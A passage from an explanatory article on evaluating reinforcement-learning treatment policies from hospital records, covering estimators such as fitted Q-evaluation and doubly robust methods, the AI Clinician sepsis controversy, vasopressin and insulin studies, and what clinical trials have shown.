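*Fitted Q-evaluation* (FQE) doesn't need patients who followed the policy throughout. It resembles the fitted Q-iteration that Ernst and colleagues used for HIV, but it assumes that the next action comes from the policy under evaluation, not that it is the best available. In each round, a model learns to predict the right-hand side of

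$$Q_{k+1}(s,a) = r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\,Q_k(s',a')$$

from the state and the action. The policy's value is then the average of $Q$ over patients' first states, with the policy choosing the first treatment.

In the ten-step example, about 700 of the 1,000 patients now provide information about the policy at each step, compared with 28 before. In effect, the method joins the first part of one patient's stay to the later part of another's. This works only if the state includes everything relevant about the two patients and the model is accurate for the treatments the policy chooses, even rare ones.

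Some researchers also use a policy's estimated value to predict mortality. A review of critical-care studies by Liu and colleagues describes how Weng and colleagues did this for blood-glucose targets in sepsis. Weng's team grouped decisions in the test data by estimated value, measured mortality in each group, and used the mortality that corresponded to their policy's average value as the prediction. But high-value decisions mostly involve patients who were less ill to begin with. The link between value and mortality across patients therefore doesn't show how much mortality would fall if doctors chose treatments with higher estimated values.

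### Combining the two approaches

*Doubly robust* estimation starts with the model's prediction and uses importance weights to correct it. Working backwards from the last step, it calculates for each patient

$$D_t = \hat V(s_t) + \frac{\pi(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t \mid s_t)}\left[r_t + \gamma D_{t+1} - \hat Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

where $\hat V$ and $\hat Q$ come from the fitted model. The bracket is the difference between what happened and what the model predicted. The policy's value is the average of $D_1$ over all patients.

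Suppose 1,000 similar patients face one decision. Doctors treat 700 of them, and 560 of those survive. The new policy would treat everyone. If the untreated patients are no different from the treated ones, the true survival rate under the policy is 80%.

| Model's predicted survival | Assumed chance of treatment | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% (wrong) | 0.7 (right) | 80% |
| 80% (right) | 0.5 (wrong) | 80% |
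| 90% (wrong) | 0.5 (wrong) | 76% |

The method needs only one of its two inputs to be right, which explains its name. But if the 300 untreated patients were sicker in some way that doctors didn't record, the true rate would be below 80% and the first two rows would be wrong as well. The correction is also weaker for long sequences, because it still depends on how many patients followed the policy.

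### The AI Clinician

In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis in intensive care*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) used weighted importance sampling to argue that their AI Clinician's policy was better than doctors' own decisions. They developed the AI Clinician on 17,083 admissions to five intensive-care units in Boston, from the MIMIC-III database, and tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American units, from the eRI database.

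The researchers took 48 variables for each patient over up to 72 hours and divided the record into four-hour steps. A clustering algorithm sorted the measurements into 750 states, and the actions were the usual 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. They estimated the transition probabilities by counting, then used policy iteration to find the best action in each state. The reward was 100 if the patient was alive after 90 days and −100 if not, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step.

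The researchers built 500 versions of the model, each from a different random 80% of the Boston admissions, and evaluated each policy on the other 20%. To keep most patients' weights from falling to zero, they assumed that the policy would choose its recommended treatment 99% of the time and something else 1% of the time. Every patient then has some weight in principle, but one treatment that differs from the policy's recommendation still cuts that weight to about a hundredth or less of what it would have been.

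The researchers chose, from 500 versions, the one with the highest lower confidence bound. Picking the best of so many favours lucky results, so the second database was an important safeguard. In that database, the policy had an estimated value of 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. It recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than doctors gave, with patients on a vasopressor 30% of the time instead of 17%.

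These values imply a very large fall in deaths. If a stay lasts 14 steps, about the average in the Boston data, the discounted final reward is 88 for a survivor and −88 for a patient who dies. Hospital mortality in eRI was 16.4%, which gives a value of about 59, close to the 56.9 estimated for the doctors. A value of 84.5 would require mortality of about 2%. Without discounting, the same value would still require mortality of about 8%.

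The policy would therefore have to prevent at least half of all deaths by adjusting only fluids and vasopressors. That is hard to believe, especially because Komorowski and colleagues note that every attempt over the previous 10 to 15 years to find a new treatment that reduces sepsis deaths had failed.

The result also depended on the model of the doctors' behaviour. The same policy clearly beat the doctors in 66.4% of 500 comparisons, each of which estimated the doctors' behaviour from a different grouping of patients into states. In the rest, the confidence intervals overlapped or the policy did worse.

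A second finding was easier to understand and attracted more attention. Patients whose average doses were closest to the recommended ones had the lowest mortality, and mortality rose as doses moved further above or below the recommendation. *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, an Imperial College London announcement by Wighton, reported this as a better chance of survival when doctors agreed with the system. It also stated that the system matched or beat the doctors' decision 98% of the time. That figure must be an estimate, because nobody observed what would have happened if the doctors had followed the system's decision instead of their own.

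### Which patients match the policy?

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) described serious problems with both kinds of evidence several months before the AI Clinician appeared. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal co-wrote the paper and also worked on the AI Clinician.

They trained a similar policy with 750 states on MIMIC-III. Of the 3,855 patients in the test group, an average of only 25 had a weight above zero. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 steps compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common treatment matched the treatment given at every step for only 167 patients.

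Ordinary importance sampling gave values many orders of magnitude outside the possible range of −100 to 100. A model-based estimate was much steadier but far too optimistic. With a discount factor of 0.95, a policy that prevented every death would have been worth about 50 for stays of the usual length, but the model-based estimate was about 70.

One weighted method gave its highest score to a policy of never treating anyone. Such a policy matches only patients who received neither fluids nor vasopressors, who were the least ill. *Unifying Cardiovascular Modelling with Deep Reinforcement Learning for Uncertainty Aware Control* (2021) explains how an agent that withheld treatment only from critically ill patients could also score highly. Doctors almost always treat such patients, so their weights would fall towards zero, and most of the deaths would disappear from the estimate. The researchers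 decided not to use off-policy evaluation (OPE).

The dose-matching result has a similar weakness. Suppose doctors give no vasopressor to 600 mildly ill patients, of whom 5% die, and a high dose to 400 severely ill patients, of whom 40% die. A policy of never giving the drug would match the doctors' doses in the group with 5% mortality and differ from them in the group with 40%. But if the drug lowers mortality among the severely ill from 50% to 40%, following that policy would raise overall mortality from 19% to 23%.

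Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality in the real data against the difference between the recommended and actual doses, and the curve was lowest where the doses matched. They did the same for a policy that chose treatments at random and for one that never treated anyone. Both produced similar curves, and for vasopressors the three were indistinguishable. A curve of this shape is therefore not evidence that a policy is good.

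### The reply to the critics

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) raised several of these objections to the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors' policy. They also tried to reproduce the model, questioned the quality of the eRI data, and worried that the policy would give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure.

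The developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), agreed in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* that the no-drug score reflects the healthiest patients, but argued that their own policy had no such advantage. It recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave, so it was further from the no-drug policy than the doctors' treatment was.

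That is a good argument against one kind of selection, but there are others. A policy that recommends plenty of vasopressors could still match mainly patients with short, simple stays, as the similar policy in Gottesman and colleagues' study did. To rule this out, the developers would need to report the effective sample size and describe the patients who had most of the weight, but their reply does neither.

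Their argument about the attempted reproduction was stronger. Jeter and colleagues used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. That sample excluded the patients for whom the hardest decision is whether to start a drug at all.

The reply also included a new test of the model, in which the developers simulated 2.5 million patient histories under the doctors' policy. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data. Because the test simulated usual care, it doesn't check the model's predictions for changed treatment.

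They reported that doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states, to show that the recommendations were not unusual. This offers some protection against extreme recommendations but does little to help evaluate the policy. Even if doctors had chosen the recommended treatment half the time in every state, only about one patient in 16,000 would have received it at each of 14 steps.

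The AI Clinician's developers conceded an important flaw in how they had matched doses. They had averaged the differences between the doses each patient received and the doses the system recommended over the whole stay, so a patient who received a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. Adding up the absolute differences gave a different result. They also emphasised that the system was a proof of concept, far from ready for clinical use, and that it needed testing in real time with patients.

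Böck, Malle and colleagues (2022), in *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*, tried to answer some of the criticisms with a new model. They shortened the time step to one hour and replaced importance sampling, which has high variance, with a simulator built from transition probabilities in the records. They reported a recovery rate more than 3% higher than the doctors'. The policy's "superhuman" performance was measured in that simulator, not in a hospital.

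### The ranking depends on the method

Luo and colleagues compared RL policies with simple alternatives that many studies omit, such as giving everyone the maximum dose. The table shows some of their results for a reward based on the NEWS2 warning score, where values closer to zero are better. DQN is a standard RL algorithm with no special safeguard against choosing rare treatments. Patients had an average return of −4.39 under their doctors' actual treatment.

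| Policy | Weighted importance sampling | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | −3.79 | −0.14 |
| Random treatment | −3.84 | −0.35 |
| CQL | −4.10 | −0.71 |
| Imitation of doctors | −4.22 | −0.36 |
| BCQ | −4.58 | −1.54 |
| No drugs | −4.58 | −1.55 |
| Maximum doses for everyone | −4.62 | −0.19 |
| IQL | −5.83 | −0.51 |

Giving everyone the maximum doses ranks seventh of these eight policies by the first method but second by the doubly robust method. No doctor would consider this policy, so its high doubly robust score is a reason to doubt that method. Random treatment scores better than three of the four RL algorithms by both methods.

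The imitation policy tries to do what the doctors did, so its estimated value should be close to −4.39. Weighted importance sampling gives −4.22, but the doubly robust estimate is −0.36. Either the model behind that estimate was badly wrong or the two columns use different scales. In both cases, a high doubly robust score doesn't show that a policy would beat the doctors.

DQN scored best on both measures but rarely agreed with the doctors. On a scale from 0 to 1, its agreement with their choices was 0.06, compared with 0.33 for CQL and 0.34 for IQL. The records therefore contain little direct evidence about the policy that appears best.

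Luo and colleagues also tried limiting the largest weights and repeatedly resampling the patients, two common ways to make importance sampling more stable. With resampling, the estimate for random treatment fell from −3.84 to −4.40, about the same as the doctors' actual result, so the apparent advantage of random treatment depended on whether the patients were resampled.

### Have newer studies solved the problem?

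Recent studies often report several estimates instead of one. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, found that their policy scored higher than clinicians on all three of their measures:

| Method | New policy | Clinicians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 | 0.58 |
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 | 0.66 |
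| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 | 0.30 |

The methods agree on which policy is better, which is encouraging, but their estimates for the clinicians range from 8.60 to 17.76, a gap about 14 times the largest difference between the policies. If all three methods estimate the same return, at least one is far off, even though the records contain the outcomes of the clinicians' patients. Comparing these estimates with the average return in the records would show which methods to distrust.

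*Evaluating Offline Reinforcement Learning for Vasopressor Management in the ICU* reached a more cautious conclusion. It compared imitation of doctors with CQL and BCQ, and estimated how well each policy would perform using weighted importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation. The estimates varied substantially and their confidence intervals overlapped, so the study couldn't establish which policy was best. All three policies sensibly gave more vasopressor when blood pressure was low.

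Another response is to design policies that are easier to evaluate. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) trains a large language model to imitate doctors' choices among the usual 25 dose combinations. At each step, the system samples several candidates from this model, and a separate value model picks one. Another language model writes the explanation only after the choice, so a persuasive explanation can't influence the treatment.

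Sampling a limited number of candidate treatments keeps the policy fairly close to what doctors do. The researchers can also calculate the exact probability of every action, which importance sampling requires and free-text advice doesn't provide. They still had to cap some extreme ratios between the policy's probabilities and the doctors', but fewer than when the value model could select any treatment.

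On MIMIC-III patients kept out of training, the doubly robust estimate of the system's value was 0.214 higher than the estimated value for clinicians, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.091 to 0.300. Fitted Q-evaluation also estimated a higher value for the system. These results are better evidence than a score that depends on 25 patients, but the two methods are not independent, because each uses a fitted model of values and both use the same records, patient states and four-hour steps.

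### Errors that the estimate shares with the policy

Off-policy evaluation (OPE) can catch errors that differ between the training data and the test data. If a rare treatment looked good because all six patients who received it happened to survive, data from new patients will probably reveal the mistake, if enough of them received the treatment. A small effective sample size shows that the policy differs too much from what doctors do. If importance sampling and fitted Q-evaluation give very different estimates, at least one of them is unreliable.

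An error that affects both sets of records in the same way is much harder to detect. Hidden confounding is the most important example. *Confounding-Robust Fitted-Q-Iteration under Observed Markovian Marginals* (2023) describes it as likely in the MIMIC-III sepsis data, because doctors probably used information that the database doesn't contain. If hidden confounding makes a policy avoid a helpful drug, as in the earlier severity example, the policy will also score well in the test records.

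The definition of the patient state can cause the same problem even when the original records are complete. Lee, Zou and Kosorok (2026), in *What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation*, studied datasets that merge patients with different histories. They proved that, for a single decision, the merged records determine a policy's value only if all patients in a merged group have the same importance weight for each treatment.

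Suppose a state combines 500 patients of type A with 500 of type B. Doctors treat 80% of type A and 20% of type B, so 400 of the 500 treated patients are type A. Of all 500 treated patients, 400 survive. We want to know how many of the 1,000 patients would survive if everyone got the treatment.

If all the deaths were among type B, treatment would save every type A patient and no type B patient, so 50% would survive. If all the deaths were among type A, 87.5% would survive. The merged records are the same either way, so adding more patients would not narrow the range. A researcher who didn't know about the two types would report 80%. The AI Clinician sorted measurements of 48 variables into only 750 states, so it could easily have merged patients whom doctors treated differently.

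Time windows can also create shared errors. For example, fitted Q-evaluation overrated the diabetes policies trained on averaged records. The rules for choosing which patients to include can create shared errors too. Ren and Liao cite research in which the share of intensive care deaths that followed withdrawal of life support ranged from 0% to 84%. Records usually have no label for decisions to withdraw life support, so Komorowski and colleagues had to infer them. They excluded patients who had received a vasopressor, were off it at the end of the data period, and died within the next 24 hours.

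This rule sensibly removes many patients whose doctors had stopped trying to save them, but it would also remove a patient who died because doctors stopped the drug too early. Suppose doctors stop the drug for 100 patients at the end of the data period and 12 die within a day. Eight of them die after a decision to give comfort care, and four die because they still needed the drug. The rule excludes all 12, so stopping the drug appears to have caused no deaths that day. Komorowski and colleagues applied the rule to both databases, so neither test could have revealed this error.

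Researchers can at least calculate how much such errors might matter. *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Evaluation in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024) estimates a policy's worst-case value when the true transition probabilities may differ from those in the data, up to a limit $\Lambda$. In a sepsis simulator, the most sophisticated of its three methods gave a value of 0.53 when no difference was allowed ($\Lambda = 1$), 0.52 at $\Lambda = 2$ and 0.34 at $\Lambda = 4$. A method that used only weights was too noisy to be useful. Its estimate rose from 0.39 at $\Lambda = 1$ to 0.53 at $\Lambda = 2$, although allowing larger differences can't improve the worst case.

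## What happened when these policies met new hospitals and real patients?

*Transportability* is whether a model built in one hospital or population also works in another. A model can fail in a new hospital even if its developers made no mistakes, because hospitals admit different patients, keep records differently and follow different practices.

An insulin policy called GLUCOSE lost much of its advantage over clinicians when it was tested on an external group of patients. In *A distributional reinforcement learning model for optimal glucose control after cardiac surgery*, researchers trained it by offline RL on 5,228 patients. Among 920 test patients, its estimated reward was 0.0, compared with −1.29 for the clinicians. In the external group of 649 patients, the figures were −0.63 and −1.02. The policy's lead shrank from 1.29 to 0.39, mostly because its own estimated reward fell and partly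 because the clinicians' rose. Its lead in insulin dosing also shrank by about two-thirds. The policy's average dose error was 0.9 units against the clinicians' 1.97 in the first group, and 1.90 against 2.24 in the external group.

The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* (2026) warns that RL estimates for sepsis may not hold in other settings or after medical practice changes. It recommends treating most advice based on these estimates as a source of hypotheses.

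### The vasopressin rule

The largest test in outside hospitals is the OVISS study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), whose reward might not have put survival first. Doctors usually treat septic shock with norepinephrine and sometimes add a second drug, vasopressin, but no randomised trial has established the best time to add it. The agent decided each hour, for up to five days, whether to start vasopressin. The researchers trained it on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals and tested it on data from 628 other patients there and 10,217 at 227 hospitals elsewhere in the United States.

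In the outside hospitals, the learned rule would have given vasopressin to 87% of patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. The rule would also have started vasopressin when patients were on a lower dose of norepinephrine (a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37). Outcomes estimated by weighted importance sampling were better under the rule than under the doctors' decisions. The researchers also compared each doctor's decisions with the rule hour by hour. After adjustment for the patients' recorded condition, matching the rule was associated with 19% lower odds of death in hospital (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

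This is an association, because doctors chose who got the drug and when. The records didn't include the source of the infection or when doctors removed it, for instance by draining an abscess. Suppose doctors drained the infection early in 60% of patients whose treatment followed the rule and in 40% of the others. If 30% of patients die after early drainage and 55% after late drainage, 40% of the first group and 45% of the second will die. The odds ratio for death is then 0.81, even though following the rule had no effect.

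Kalimouttou and colleagues measured how strong such a hidden factor would have to be. Their *E-value* of 1.46 means that it could explain the whole result only if it were linked to both following the rule and survival, each by a factor of at least 1.46. Applying the same formula to the weaker end of the confidence interval gives about 1.27, which is not a high threshold. Kalimouttou and colleagues suggest that early vasopressin may be a sign of more vigilant care, which could save lives in other ways.

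They also looked for effects that the rule couldn't have, such as a change in whether patients died in odd-numbered or even-numbered time blocks, and found none. But vigilant care wouldn't change that either, so the test couldn't detect confounding from such care. A more useful check compared three simple rules, such as starting vasopressin when lactate exceeds 4, with the doctors' decisions. All three rules were associated with higher mortality, so the method doesn't make every rule look better than the doctors' decisions.

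The result was sensitive to the modelling choices. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio rose to 0.91 and its interval included 1. The association also lost statistical significance with two-hour time steps, or when every part of the reward had the same weight.

The association was in the same direction in all three outside databases, which is encouraging because the hospitals differed a lot. Doctors typically added vasopressin when the norepinephrine dose reached 0.14 in the California hospitals, but waited until 0.60 in the 18 Pennsylvania hospitals that supplied most of the outside patients. An agent that learned in California could therefore misjudge a Pennsylvania patient on a dose of 0.40 without vasopressin, because such a patient is ordinary there but would be an exception in California, perhaps one whose doctor had a reason to withhold the drug.

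Even the same variable can mean different things in different datasets. Ventilation was one of the agent's inputs, and at the start of shock, 57% of the Pennsylvania patients were recorded as being on a ventilator, compared with 1% in the Boston data. A gap that large probably reflects differences in record-keeping as well as in medicine.

A randomised trial could test whether following the rule lowers mortality. If it lowered mortality from 40% to 35%, about what an odds ratio of 0.81 implies, the trial would need roughly 1,500 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

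### The AI Clinician in London

Developers can also run a policy in *shadow mode*. The software receives data from current patients and recommends doses, but their doctors don't see the advice. This tests whether the software works with live records and current practice, but not whether the advice helps, since nobody acts on it.

The AI Clinician's developers planned to include 15 patients from two hospital trusts in Britain's National Health Service in Imperial College London's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, known as XP1. According to the registration, the system could reduce mortality by an estimated 10% in relative terms. That is far more plausible than the reduction of at least half implied by the 2018 paper's estimate.

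The next study, Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP2*, took the system to the bedside, with a plan to run it in real time for 64 patients in four intensive-care units. Senior doctors would see each recommended dose and record whether it seemed appropriate, too high or too low. They would also record whether it changed their prescription, and whether they would intervene if a machine were about to give it. The study has no comparison group, and its main measures are practical, such as how often the system fails to produce a recommendation. The developers describe it as preparation for a large randomised trial.

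XP2 was due to run from February to June 2023. Its registry entry, which Imperial College London last updated in February 2023, contains no results. The evidence on how doctors respond to the AI Clinician's advice comes from interviews and experiments instead.

*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), which presents a tool for exploring the AI Clinician's recommendations, notes that they often depart from bedside clinicians' best understanding. In *Exploring the Integration of AI in Sepsis Management*, Micocci, Kettley-Linsell and colleagues (2024) interviewed a small group of intensive-care doctors and nurses in London. They showed some of them the AI Clinician's doses for one real patient, a 45-year-old on a ventilator. Four hours into treatment, the system recommended a twentieth of the vasopressor dose the patient was receiving and about six times as much fluid, although it generally tends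 to recommend more vasopressor and less fluid.

The patient was producing very little urine, so one nurse worried that extra fluid would build up. A junior doctor would follow the system at night only if its advice was sensible and agreed with the doctor's own view. If most doctors did the same, the system would rarely change treatment, so it could deliver little of the benefit its developers predicted.

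### Would doctors stop a dangerous dose?

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, patient charts and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis, chose doses, saw an AI recommendation and chose again. Two of the six recommendations were dangerous, such as a large increase in vasopressor for a patient whose blood pressure was already high. The researchers then asked whether the doctor would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it.

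The doctors would have stopped 83% of the 76 dangerous recommendations. They asked for a senior colleague's opinion on another 9%, which left about six that nobody stopped or questioned. When the nurse, following a script, argued for the machine's advice, two junior doctors changed their minds and accepted a dangerous dose.

The doctors would also have stopped 29% of the safe doses, and a usable system would recommend far more safe doses than dangerous ones. If one recommendation in 100 were dangerous, doctors who behaved the same way would stop 83 dangerous doses and 2,871 safe ones in every 10,000 recommendations. They would let 17 dangerous doses through, and the frequent false alarms might make them less careful over time.

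Doctors can also stop a recommended dose and still be influenced by it. After a dangerous recommendation, the doctors' own vasopressor doses changed by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.01 after a safe one. That is a substantial change, since the typical norepinephrine dose at the start of shock ranged from 0.05 to 0.26 in the vasopressin study's databases.

The experiment is more realistic than a questionnaire, but it probably overestimates how well doctors would catch an RL agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves, made the dangerous ones extreme, and put the doctors under no time pressure. A real agent's errors may be subtler, like the rebuilt AI Clinician's advice to restart drugs for a patient recovering from heart surgery.

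An earlier experiment, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), used the AI Clinician's real suggestions for 24 written patient cases. Festor and colleagues report that AI advice significantly changed what doctors prescribed in that experiment.

Explanations may not help doctors catch errors. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the eye movements of 19 doctors from the simulated ward. The doctors looked at the AI screen about a third more often when its advice was dangerous, but almost all the extra attention went to the recommended dose. They rated the explanations as useful but didn't look at them noticeably more often. With only 19 doctors, the study could have missed a real difference.

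### When doctors improve on bad advice

An off-policy estimate assumes that doctors follow the policy. But they may reject or change its advice, so the effect on patients could be better or worse than estimated.

Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, using a sepsis system that isn't strictly RL because it doesn't plan a sequence of treatments. It finds similar patients in past records and recommends the treatment with the lowest estimated risk of death. They evaluated it on 6,928 patients with weighted importance sampling, as is done for many RL policies, and its recommendations scored 2.97 points higher overall than the clinicians' decisions.

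The system performed significantly worse for patients with abnormal results in several organ systems than for other patients, a difference the average does not show. It scored 2.98 points lower than the clinicians for these patients, but that estimate was too imprecise to establish that it was worse than they were. Doctors most want help with complicated cases, because guidelines already cover the simple ones.

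The researchers then gave 228 American critical-care physicians up to six complicated written cases. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible treatment. Each physician decided one case without advice and saw one of three kinds of advice for the others:

| What physicians saw | Chose an optimal treatment | Would have, by always following the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | – |
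| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians who saw a single recommendation did far better than they would have by simply following it. When the recommendation was poor, they often chose a treatment one step away, such as the next level of fluid, and these neighbouring treatments were much more likely to be optimal than those further away. Several physicians wrote that the advice made them think harder about the case.

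None of the three kinds of advice led to significantly better decisions than no advice, so the experiment doesn't establish that the system helps. It also measured agreement with five experts on written cases rather than patient outcomes. But it suggests that a policy with a poor score could still be useful to a doctor who treats it as a second opinion.

### Sixteen patients treated on a policy's advice

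*RL-DITR*, the insulin system in *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, went further than the sepsis systems by guiding the treatment of real patients. People with type 2 diabetes respond poorly to their own insulin, and some need injections. The researchers used records from 12,981 hospital patients in Shanghai, covering almost 120,000 days of treatment, and divided each day into seven points: before and after each meal, and at bedtime.

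The system has two parts. The *patient model* is a learned simulator that compresses a patient's history into a latent state, $s_t$, and predicts the next state and the reward, $r_t$, after an insulin dose, $a_t$:

$$s_{t+1},\, r_t = f(s_t, a_t)$$

Another part of the model uses the state to predict the glucose level and the chance that it will be between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/l (70 to 180 mg/dl). Running the model forward seven steps gives a forecast for the next day.

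The forecasts were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/l, and by 2.28 in patients from outside the development data. With an error of that size, a patient with a forecast of 5.5, well inside the target range, could have a reading of 3.4, which is too low.

The *policy model* chooses the doses. It learns partly by earning reward in the patient model and partly by imitating doctors' doses. The imitation keeps the policy close to usual care, and its doses differed from the doctors' by only 1.1 units on average. As with BCQ, staying close to what doctors do limits how much the policy can improve on it.

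The researchers compared the system with 15 physicians on 40 past patients, using doses agreed by an expert panel as the standard. The system's doses were off by an average of 1.18 units. Junior physicians were off by 1.46, those with four to seven years' experience by 1.27, and senior physicians by 0.95. In a second group of 45 patients, experts who didn't know the source of each plan preferred the system's plan to the treating physician's about 65% of the time. These results suggest that the system doses insulin much as a fairly experienced doctor would. They can't show that it doses better than the experts, because any departure from the panel's dose counted as an error.

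The system then guided the treatment of 16 hospital patients for five days. Doctors reviewed its recommendations and adopted 90.2% of them.

| Measure | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Average glucose (mmol/l) | 11.1 | 8.6 |
| Time between 3.9 and 10.0 | 61.4% | 85.5% |
| Time above 10.0 | 37.5% | 13.6% |
| Time below 3.9 | 1.2% | 1.3% |

The patients' glucose fell substantially, while their time with low glucose stayed under 20 minutes a day. None of them had a severe episode of low glucose.

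But the trial had no control group, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the system. The patients had entered hospital to get their glucose under control, and they received hospital meals and specialist care. Any competent doctor would have raised their insulin over the five days if their glucose stayed high. Doctors also rejected about a tenth of the recommendations, possibly the worst ones, so the trial tested the system combined with the doctors' supervision.

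Sixteen patients are too few to establish safety. Even if one in six patients had a severe episode of low glucose during such treatment, there would be about a 5% chance that none of these 16 would.

The results may not carry over to other patients either. About 92% of the people in the records were Han Chinese, and the researchers excluded patients with acute illness or surgery and those taking steroids, which raise glucose. Hospital patients also eat regular meals, so the same dose could be too large for someone at home who skips lunch.

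### What have randomised trials tested?

*Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial of a system called iNCDSS. Hospital patients with type 2 diabetes had their insulin doses adjusted either by the system or by physicians, and were not told which. Endocrinologists had already decided whether each patient needed to start insulin or change regimen, so the trial compared only ways of adjusting doses.

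*Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (2026), a review, reports that over five days, patients treated with the system spent 76.4% of the time in the target range, compared with 73.6% for those whose doses senior endocrinologists adjusted. The difference was 2.7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0. The system could therefore have reduced patients' time in range by about 40 minutes a day or increased it by almost two hours. The trial met its goal of showing that the system wasn't unacceptably worse than specialists, which could be valuable in a hospital that has few of them.

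The physicians' patients also did well, so specialists can achieve good glucose control in hospital without an RL policy. Because the RL-DITR trial had no control group, we can't tell how much the policy contributed to its results.

The review describes iNCDSS as driven by machine learning, but that isn't enough to count the trial as evidence for RL, since many machine-learning systems predict a dose directly, without learning from reward or planning ahead. The same caution applies to *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses* (Kobayati, El Fathi and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in adults with type 1 diabetes. A Bayesian system revises its estimates about a person as new readings arrive, without needing a policy trained by reward. *Glycemic Efficacy and Safety by Using Insulin Degludec and Aspart* (Aberer, Hochfellner and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study without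 a control group, also tested software that calculates insulin doses.

The SMART trial in HIV and the abiraterone trial in prostate cancer tested fixed treatment rules written by people. Such trials can support or undermine the idea behind an RL policy, but a learned policy may treat the same patient quite differently than those rules would.

Kalimouttou and colleagues cite two studies that are closer to a test of RL. Jafar and colleagues (2024) reported both simulated and clinical results for an insulin adviser that combines RL with a search for similar cases. The REINFORCE trial (Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues, 2024) used RL to personalise messages encouraging people to take their medicine. An agent can learn from real patients more safely when it is choosing messages, because a poor message is much less dangerous than a poor dose.

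Some work on insulin pumps that need no input from the patient is still in simulation. The review *On the road to fully automated insulin delivery* (2026) describes an RL method that researchers evaluated on virtual patients who ate without telling the system.

### Why has diabetes gone further than Alzheimer's disease?

Insulin acts within hours, and a cheap test shows whether glucose rose or fell. RL-DITR forecasts one day ahead, so its developers can check a whole forecast by the next evening. ALPACA can simulate up to 11 years of treatment, so comparing a full simulation with a real patient who started the same treatment today would take until the late 2030s.

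Measurement is also much harder in Alzheimer's. In ALPACA, measurement error is about ten times as large as an untreated patient's decline over six months. A treatment that halved the decline would reduce the loss by only 0.02 memory points in that time. If measurement error were the only source of variation, a six-month trial would need almost 7,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. A three-year trial would need about 190, because the benefit would have grown to 0.12 points. Real trials would need more because people also decline at different rates. The RL-DITR trial, by contrast, detected a change in glucose in 16 people within five days.

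Doctors can also correct many insulin errors. If glucose is 14 mmol/l after lunch, they can increase the next dose, and a patient whose glucose is slightly low can eat something. A doctor who follows bad advice about Alzheimer's may not discover the mistake for years, and can't restore the brain tissue the patient has lost by then.

Fast feedback, however, is useful only if it reflects how patients fare later. A vasopressor raises blood pressure within minutes, but the patient may still die, so sepsis researchers can't judge a policy by blood pressure alone. Diabetes researchers can use glucose because decades of research link it to later damage to the eyes, kidneys and nerves, though a five-day trial can show only that glucose improved, not that patients will have fewer complications. Researchers could test an Alzheimer's policy faster with a similar early measurement, but only if changing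 that measurement through treatment reliably changed patients' memory years later.
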